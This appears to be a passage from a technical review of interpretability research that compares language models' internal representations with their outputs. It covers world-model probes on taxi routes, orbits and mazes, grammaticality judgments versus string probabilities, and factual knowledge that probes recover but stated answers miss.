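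The model's position signal weakens when a ride is unlike the training data. Training rides began a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs in the map-drawing test were a median of 32 moves apart. The longer trips made it more common for the model to be at least 60 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go. Such states made up 0.1% of normal rides and 5.4% of test rides, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues produced the same failures by weakening the signal and adding noise in healthy states. Clearing the noise just before an illegal move removed 63% to 90% of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure.

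Most errors in tracking the taxi's position do no harm, because the model tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves along similar directions. When the model loses track of the taxi, it can often still choose a legal turn, and it can then recover the taxi's position from earlier points in the ride. In this test, the taxi's position remained decodable with 99% accuracy, 81% of rides reached the goal, and 8.5% included an illegal move.

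These slips probably also explain why the control with random errors was misleading. When the researchers pushed healthy activations toward a wrong intersection, every resulting illegal move would have been legal at that intersection. The model's errors match real streets at the wrong intersection, so they can distort a reconstructed map in ways that randomly changed moves do not.

### Two routes to the same corner

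Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. This includes the 94 pairs that failed the compression test, which seems to measure directly whether a model recognizes that two routes end at the same place.

The problem arises later, in the continuations, because every token has to clear the 1% cutoff. For distant destinations, a typical continuation has about 85 moves, so 30 continuations contain about 2,550 tokens. If each token had an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of falling below the cutoff, only 28% of pairs would pass.

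An experiment confirmed that the compression score depends on the length of the trip. The researchers kept the same pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination. The score was 0.983 with destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.167 with destinations 61 to 99 moves away. Across all distances, both routes still decoded to the right intersection 99.8% of the time. The score can also be too high, because a model can accept the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.404 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

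As a final test, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction of the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. The edit closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score for legal rides, a quarter for detours, and a third for compression. Part of the remaining gap may come from noise, which this edit does not remove. A weak position signal is a major cause of the failures, but the experiment does not show that it is the only one.

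Vafa and colleagues were partly right. They defined recovering a map in terms of outputs, as accepting all and only the legal routes, and the random-walks model still does not meet that definition. It also still gives poor directions to a driver who meets many detours. But they were wrong to infer from the bad routes that the model's internal map was incoherent.

### Models trained on shortest paths

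For the other two models, the inference largely holds. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted by street probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
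| Intersections with the exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering with the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The models trained on shortest paths can tell which direction to head but represent little of the street layout. That seems to be enough for trips like those in their training data, but useless once a detour takes the taxi somewhere unusual. The amount of training data does not explain the difference between these models and the random-walks model. The noisy-shortest-paths model has the same architecture as the random-walks model and was trained on more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion.

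The 12.7% figure depends on the decoding method. In a separate comparison on the shortest-paths model, a trained linear probe decoded the position correctly 92.3% of the time, close to the original 91%, while the method based on averages did so 53.9% of the time. But teleportation succeeded in only 20.5% of scenes with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with those from the averages method. So the activations contain much information about position, but there is little sign that the model uses it the way the random-walks model does.

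Changing the training objective can improve the routes further. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the random walks to predict the next token as usual. They also trained a small extra network to predict the model's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. This encourages the model to store everything it needs from the past in a single vector. Compared with ordinary training, compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours rose from 85% to 95%. The reconstructed map still contained false streets, but they were few and mostly local.

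The improvement probably has little to do with how well the models represent the intersections. Beckmann and colleagues could decode 99.9% of intersections from the model with the new objective and 99.7% from the one without it. The two models differed more in how often a wrong intersection became the most active one during difficult rides. This happened at 0.24% of steps with the new objective, 0.56% without it, and 1.52% in the original random-walks model. The smaller models had made six passes through the training data instead of one, which may explain some of their advantage over the original.

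### Orbits without gravity

A model might use a map for the task it was trained on and still make no use of it when learning a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read activations. The researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each state of the supposed world model, fine-tune the model on 100 labeled examples, and record its predictions m(x) for new inputs. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, the two scores are

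R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

before rescaling so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. R-IB is high if the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs with different states differently. This is behavioral evidence, but it goes beyond prompting, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

Their main example is a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it in a version of the test for continuous quantities and found little sign that it generalized according to the planets' masses, positions and velocities. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force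 is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. It returned Newton's law every time for a predictor that was given the true state.

In this case the internal evidence agrees with the behavior. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the same orbit model, which represents each coordinate with 7,000 separate tokens. The best linear readout of position from the token vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor map makes it hard to calculate a force that depends on distance, though a better map could be encoded nonlinearly.

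Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates. When a model received 100 past positions, probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The model with the longer history made more accurate predictions, so a researcher who took accuracy as a sign that a model had learned the law of gravity would have chosen the wrong model. These results come from probes alone, so they show only what can be decoded from the models.

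On the same test, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while one with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game gave no advantage on this test, although edits to Othello-GPT show that such a model can use an internal board to choose its moves. Both findings can be true because fine-tuning on a small dataset does not have to draw on the encoding the model uses to predict moves.

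Vafa and colleagues found that their models tended to group boards with the same legal moves, and took this as a sign that the models track only as much of the board as they need. The taxi model also groups intersections by their legal moves, yet it has a distinct, usable direction for nearly every intersection. Grouping by legal moves is therefore not evidence that a model lacks the finer distinctions.

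### Judging moves against a decoded map

A wrong move can come from a bad map or from bad use of a good one, so it makes sense to judge a model's moves against its own map. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave the model each maze in full as text, with sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and it moved toward a goal one square at a time.

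The researchers trained probes to classify each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe classified around 70% of squares correctly. In 11×11 mazes, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures reflects an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

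The numbers are less conclusive than they look. Up to two of the four possible moves can be optimal in an open area, so some moves that are mistakes in the real maze will be optimal on an incorrect map by chance. In most conditions, the model's moves also matched the real maze more often than the decoded one. The researchers attribute this to reducing an imprecise estimate to a single position. The match with the decoded maze improved when they allowed several candidate positions, but extra candidates also make a chance match more likely.

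They did not find an equivalent of teleportation. Replacing activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. Replacing them had an effect only when it was done at all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. The decoded map may resemble the one that guides GPT-OSS-20B, but so far the evidence shows only that a probe can recover the decoded map.

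## Grammar: asking for a judgment and measuring sentence probability

In English, a plural subject takes "care" and a singular one takes "cares". To test whether a language model has learned this rule, researchers can ask it whether a sentence is acceptable or compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and an incorrect one. Both methods use only the model's outputs, yet they often give different results for the same model. Researchers who want to compare a model's behavior with its activations therefore have to decide first which behavior to measure.

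### One pair, tested both ways

"The patients care for Adam." and "The patient care for Adam." form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one small feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. They come from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. To score a sentence, researchers multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, or equivalently add up the logarithms:

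log P(sentence) = Σₙ log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher total. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out "The", which both sentences share.

| Token | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "patients" / "patient" | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| "care" | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| "for" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Adam" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Period | 0.2 | 0.01 |
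| Product | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |

The correct sentence is 20 times as likely, a difference of 3.0 in natural logarithms, so the model passes. It would have failed a test based only on the verb, because "patient care" is also a noun phrase, as in "The patient care for Adam was excellent." Here the period rules out this reading.

For the other test, *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to judge whether a text is "linguistically acceptable" and to answer only "yes" or "no". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.80 and 0.15 for the correct sentence, and 0.70 and 0.25 for the incorrect one. The model answers "yes" both times and scores 50%, the same as a program that always prints "yes". But log(yes/no) is still higher for the correct sentence (1.7)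 than for the incorrect one (1.0). The model's answers hide this difference because of a bias toward "yes", which also affects its factual and logical judgments.

### Why probability needs a pair

A sentence's probability depends on its content as well as its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two. Let m be the message a writer wants to express, and let g be 1 if the writer follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not. The probability of a sentence s is then

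P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m),

summed over all messages and both values of g. If errors are rare, with probability ε, this gives approximately

log P(s) ≈ log P(m) for a correct sentence, and

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c for a version with one error,

where c is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. This works only if both sentences express nearly the same message. GPT-2, for example, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people write about one moon much more often than about several.

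Critics such as Evelina Leivada object that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner. If probabilities reflected grammar, they argue, some cutoff should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues found no such cutoff in GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. Even with the best of five scoring formulas, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one no more than 75% of the time, though the models chose correctly in about 80% of matched pairs. The formula for sentence probability predicts this overlap, because messages vary so much in probability. That is a good defense of minimal pairs, but it also means that the probability of a single sentence is weak evidence of whether it is grammatical.

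### What a failed question leaves open

The systematic comparison of the two methods began with Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. They tested three Flan-T5 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In four experiments, they compared probabilities measured directly with the models' responses to three kinds of prompt:

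1. Predict the last word of a sentence.
2. Choose the more plausible last word, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the".
3. Judge whether a single sentence is good English.
4. Choose the better sentence of a minimal pair.

The last two experiments used 735 pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, SyntaxGym. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. In the third experiment, direct measurement had an advantage because it compared two sentences, while the question required a separate verdict on each. The fourth experiment removed that advantage by showing the model both sentences. Accuracy on the questions rose for every model that had been above chance, but direct measurement was still usually more accurate. Across the experiments, answers tended to match the direct measurements less closely as the task and wording became less like next-word prediction.

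A model can fail such a question for reasons unrelated to the rule. It has to connect the word "acceptable" with the relevant property, judge whether the quoted sentence has that property, and answer "yes" or "no". Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". That model could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other and still be unable to answer. Hu and Levy therefore conclude that failing these questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

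The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees. Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge, from performance, which also depends on factors such as memory and attention. Katzir argues that performance cannot account for language models' errors, since extra time would not change their answers, and that the errors show a lack of competence. But a model with fixed weights can rank two sentences correctly by probability and still answer a question about them incorrectly. The wrong answer shows that the model lacks some ability, but not necessarily a grammatical one.

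Probabilities can also understate what a model has learned. In a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 gave the correct sentence a higher probability about 60% of the time, but picked it 80% of the time when asked.

### Larger models do better when asked

The 2023 result depends partly on the size of the models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters were more accurate when measured by sentence probability, while the larger ones were more accurate when asked for a judgment.

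Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found an even larger reversal in a test of emphasis. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. When scored by the probabilities they gave the sentences, all 17 models did better than chance on 282 such pairs. But the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences. Asking about one sentence at a time worked much less well.

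Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom produce capitals or bold type unprompted, so the probabilities of sentences containing them are less informative. This matters less when the emphasis is already in the prompt. To test this explanation, Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of symbols instead. Accuracy generally fell, but less for asking the model to choose between two sentences than for comparing their probabilities. The number of cases in which asking was significantly more accurate rose from five to twelve.

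### Whose probabilities the answers track

Even when both methods give accurate results, the answers may not draw on the knowledge that determines a model's sentence probabilities. Song and colleagues tested this by giving each pair two scores. The first is the difference in log-probability:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The second comes from a question in which the model answers "1" or "2". To cancel any preference for one position, they asked it twice, with S₁ listed first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂:

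ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

If a model's answers rely on privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows the ΔDirect of a very similar model. The researchers tested 1,048 sentence pairs from BLiMP and a linguistics journal and found no such advantage. Some of the prompts asked explicitly which sentence the model was more likely to produce. Among closely related OLMo models, some of which differed only in the random order of their training data, a model's answers correlated at 0.362 on average with another model's probabilities and at 0.363 with its own.

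This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's messy-crib study, in which outsiders' predictions nearly matched the participants' own reports. The models' answers reflect a good deal about English, but so far they have shown nothing specific to the model giving them. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, even with nonsense text that had no right answer.

The finding is a null result, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A difference is also hardest to detect between the most closely related models, because their sentence probabilities are nearly the same. Comparisons with less similar models, adjusted for how similar their probabilities were, revealed no advantage either. Pasternak accepts that answers and probabilities may draw on different knowledge but doubts that this makes the answers less important. A language model has to interpret text as well as produce it,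 and questions may test interpretation while probabilities test production.

### Between the sentence and the answer

Probes can help locate where a wrong answer arises. Waldis and colleagues tested models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 families on five yes/no tasks covering grammar, stereotypes, consistent reasoning, everyday knowledge and characters' beliefs. They placed the instruction before or after the text to be judged, or replaced it with four worked examples. One set of linear probes predicted the correct judgment from activations at the tokens of the text ("sample tokens"), and another from activations at the output tokens, where the model gives its answer.

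They then compared probe accuracy with the accuracy of the answers across models, tasks and prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ was −0.15 for probes on the sample tokens and 0.62 for probes on the output tokens. So a model could do poorly on a task even though a probe could recover the correct judgments from its activations at the sample tokens. The figure for the output tokens may be high partly because activations at an output token also carry information about the token itself, which a probe could use to read off the answer. Agreement between the output probes and the answers was highest in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

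The three kinds of prompt produced the same answer on only 48% of items. Yet probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the sample tokens, compared with ±2.2 at the output tokens. These models pass information only forward through a text, so an instruction after a sentence cannot affect the activations at that sentence. Putting the instruction first could have changed those activations, but it made little difference to what the probes recovered.

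This suggests that much of the models' sensitivity to prompts arises when they turn information into an answer. If a model accepts "The patients care for Adam" under one wording and rejects it under another, that is weak evidence that its activations at the sentence differ in any way that matters for grammar. The researchers also reversed the labels, so that "no" meant acceptable. The share of correct answers fell by up to 20.9 percentage points, but what the probes could decode changed only slightly.

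When Waldis and colleagues blocked attention from the instruction to all later tokens, correct answers fell by 58 percentage points. Probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the sample tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. When they blocked attention only from the instruction to the text, correct answers fell by 4 points.

Most of the 58-point drop probably reflects the format of the answers, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had averaged about 66% with the instruction first, so the drop leaves them at roughly 8%, far below the 50% they would score by answering "yes" or "no" at random. They must often have stopped giving a valid answer. The researchers acknowledge that blocking the instruction may also remove the cue to answer "yes" or "no", and they treat the figure as an upper bound.

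Grammar is also the task that fits their account least well. On BLiMP alone, the correlations with individual answers were 0.37 for the sample tokens and 0.56 for the output tokens, and blocking attention from the instruction to the sentence lowered performance by 13 points. The instruction seems to have some effect on how a model processes a sentence when judging its grammar.

### Parse trees that do not predict performance

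It would be tempting to conclude that probes measure a model's knowledge of grammar better than its outputs do. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, give reason to doubt it. They trained probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters to recover a sentence's parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The patients care for Adam", a link joins "patients" to "care", and another joins "The" to "patients", so "The" is two links from "care". One of the probes learns a matrix B such that

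‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j,

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at the two words. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers.

If this structure explained how well models handle grammar, models with better probe scores should more often assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. Across all of BLiMP, there was no significant relationship between probe scores and accuracy for any of the three types of syntax probe. Scores from the probe described above accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, after adjustment for chance fit. Two of the three types predicted accuracy on one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between words like "herself" and the words they refer to. But a control probe, trained on similarity in word meaning instead of syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word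 forms, so an isolated result like this may well be a coincidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual links that should matter, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four difficult test sets, for most models, either the probe found the link and the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in about 40% to 60% of cases. This may be because the link alone is not enough to judge the pair. In the intended reading, "care" has the same link to "patient" as to "patients", so the model also needs to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

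Models may still use parse trees despite this result. The study covers only English and certain kinds of probe, and because it compares models, it could miss a structure that all of them use about equally well. Still, both this study and the one by Waldis and colleagues found that what probes recover at a sentence's words can predict a model's performance poorly. Waldis and colleagues infer that models fail to express information they have encoded, while Agarwal and colleagues infer that the probes do not capture what determines performance. A weak correlation is compatible with both explanations.

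Changing the encoded parse would be a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy that used probes to edit syntactic information in the activations. The edits could change the models' behavior predictably, but not consistently across models or probes.

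## Factual knowledge that the stated answer leaves out

A model that gets a factual question wrong may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it and output something else. An accuracy score counts both as the same error. Several studies have compared models' activations with their answers and concluded that the models have knowledge they do not express. The token probabilities behind a wrong answer can contain much of the information that a probe extracts from the activations, so showing that the probe is needed requires comparing it with those probabilities as well as with the stated answer.

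### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of knowledge that applies to outputs and activations alike. Take a question q, a set A of correct answers, a set W of plausible wrong ones, and a scoring function S that uses the model to give every answer a number. The model's knowledge according to S is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

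K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (|A| · |W|),

where a is in A and w is in W. Knowledge is perfect if K = 1. An external scoring function may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external function.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three kinds of score for six answers from Gemma 2 9B. P(True) is the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

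| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When the score is the probability of generating the answer, "Volvo" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. When the score is P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", but ties do not count. The probe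 scores the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, so K is 1. However, all of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so as a classifier with the usual cutoff it would reject every answer, including the correct ones. This does not affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores.

### Answers that 1,000 samples miss

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected over 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model grade them. They added the dataset's correct answer when it was missing, which was the case for 64% of questions. The probe was a linear classifier trained on other facts, mostly ones the model had answered correctly.

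The probe had a higher average K than the best external score, which was always P(True), in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. The gap averaged 40% of the external score and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. Letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been added to the list.

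The definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible external function, but the study tested only three. None of them was trained for the task, whereas the probe was trained on labeled answers. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the model's top logits, which Fedzechkina and colleagues found can contain information the answer omits. The study therefore shows a gap between a trained probe and the standard ways of scoring answers from outputs. The gap between the information in the activations and in the outputs may be smaller.

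An answer that never appears under one prompt may also appear under another. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models that can reason before they answer, with the reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, more questions had at least one correct answer among up to 100 samples. For Qwen3-32B on one benchmark, the share nearly doubled. Most of these questions asked for a single fact and required no deduction. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Most of the rest seems to come from recalling related facts first. The researchers did not run this test on the three models from 2025, so nobody knows how many of those unsampled answers reasoning would have produced.

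Prompting can separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without a probe. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models passages from Wikipedia that stop just before a fact, such as the name of the club where Oasis played its first gig. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it in that context. They then asked about the same fact without the passage and in both directions (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club).

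GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they answered without reasoning. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where a model only has to recognize the answer. With reasoning, models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt would bring out some of the knowledge that appears hidden. Their method cannot rule out knowledge that no prompt can bring out, because it counts a fact as encoded only if some prompt elicits it.

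### A model that always answers YES

A model can also get yes/no questions wrong for a much simpler reason, which is that it gives the same answer every time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, 1,200 sets of premises with a possible conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises. The other half were versions with one change that made them invalid, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%.

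A linear probe on the model's activations could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. The probe had an AUC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in its training data. The AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 means the scores carry no information. The AUC resembles K, except that it compares scores across questions.

Most studies would stop there and report hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues also looked at the margin between the two logits,

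m = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Without any training, the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Suppose that a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5. The model answers YES to both, but a cutoff of 2.93 gives the right answer for each. The researchers obtained about this cutoff by fitting one number to other types of argument, and using it instead of zero raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%.

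The correction does not need labeled examples. Using the median margin as the cutoff gave the same 81.0%, and this requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. *RBCorr* (2026) applies a similar idea to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the options, an unbiased model should give each option the same average log-probability, so any difference is a bias to subtract. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new cutoff. They moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after).

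The table follows the verdict from the activations to the text in three sizes of the same model.

| What the researchers used | Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with a probe | AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin between YES and NO | AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Margin with a fitted cutoff | Accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| The more likely of YES and NO | Accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
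| Freely generated text | Accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The smallest model loses a little of the information between the activations and the margin, and the rest when the software compares the margin with zero. The 8B model's margins are fine, but 113 of its 1,200 written responses contain neither YES nor NO.

The position of the cutoff also explains much of the models' sensitivity to wording. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin varied much less. A low score on a balanced set of yes/no questions is therefore weak evidence of missing knowledge unless the researcher has checked how often the model answers yes.

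Not all of this is knowledge of logic. A probe on activations from runs without the premises still reached 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions are implausible in themselves. Conclusions that swap the roles of two things but keep the same words provide better evidence. On those, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Causal direction and the word "Yes"

A similar bias may partly explain a more dramatic result in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026). Ding and Zhang tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions from CLadder, a causal reasoning benchmark. The prompt in each question contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that fits the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes/No answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the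 time, and larger models did no better. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it.

The researchers argue that blindly answering "Yes" cannot explain the low scores, because "Yes" is correct for only 47.5% of the questions. But a model that always says "Yes" would score 47.5%, and two of their models came close to doing that. Mistral-7B said "Yes" 95% of the time and the 72B model 92.5%, while the 32B model said it only 18.8% of the time. The main comparison is between the probe and the final answer, so it doesn't test whether the margin between the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" already ranks the questions correctly. The researchers have released these probabilities for each question, so this should be easy to check.

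Their other results suggest that outputs contain much of the information. When Qwen2.5-7B chose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause, it was right 98.8% of the time. The paper describes the correct arrow as option A throughout, so a preference for the first option could have raised the score. A preference for the letter A doesn't explain the score by itself, though, because the model chose A less than 40% of the time when A meant "Yes, c causes e" and B meant "No".

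Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the probe's labels partly coincide with the format of the question, and they rest their claim on a more carefully controlled set of 144 questions. On that set, the probe and the 14B model's stated answers were both right every time. These results support the claim that causal direction can be decoded from the activations, but they show no gap between the activations and the answers. Probes trained on one wording of the original questions averaged only 67.2% accuracy on other wordings.

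Ding and Zhang tried activation patching on 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered incorrectly. They replaced the activations at the last token with those from a question the model had answered correctly. This fixed 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for a random replacement. But they patched the model's last layer, and the unembedding uses only that final vector, so the patch amounts to substituting the other question's answer. The result provides little evidence about what the model had encoded for the question it got wrong.

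A more informative intervention removed a single direction at the same layer, which eliminated 96% of the difference in output probabilities between an ordinary causal question and its reversal. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Information about causal direction therefore did affect the output probabilities, at least for those 30 pairs.

### Where a probe still adds something

A misplaced cutoff cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change that order. They compared two rankings, as Villuri and colleagues did when they compared the probe's AUC with the margin's. The difference in AUC was small, falling from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The difference may be larger for facts than for logic, or the external scores for facts may have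 been too weak. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) lists ways the probability of "YES" can be an unfairly weak baseline, including a poor choice of which tokens count as a verdict and probabilities so close to their limit that their order becomes arbitrary. The tie at 0.980 in the Volvo example may be due to probabilities being too close to their limit.

Probes seem most useful when a model has done part of a computation. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B descriptions of short walks on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was correct. The model again answered YES every time. For walks of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the activations held information that was largely absent from the two logits. For walks of four to six steps, both were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581), and there was little for either method to recover.

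Some failures of the outputs can be fixed without a probe even when a new cutoff cannot fix them. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for valid conclusions and "A" for invalid ones, the margin's AUC was as low as 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backward. A few labeled examples would reveal this, and reversing the margin's sign would raise the AUC to 0.97.

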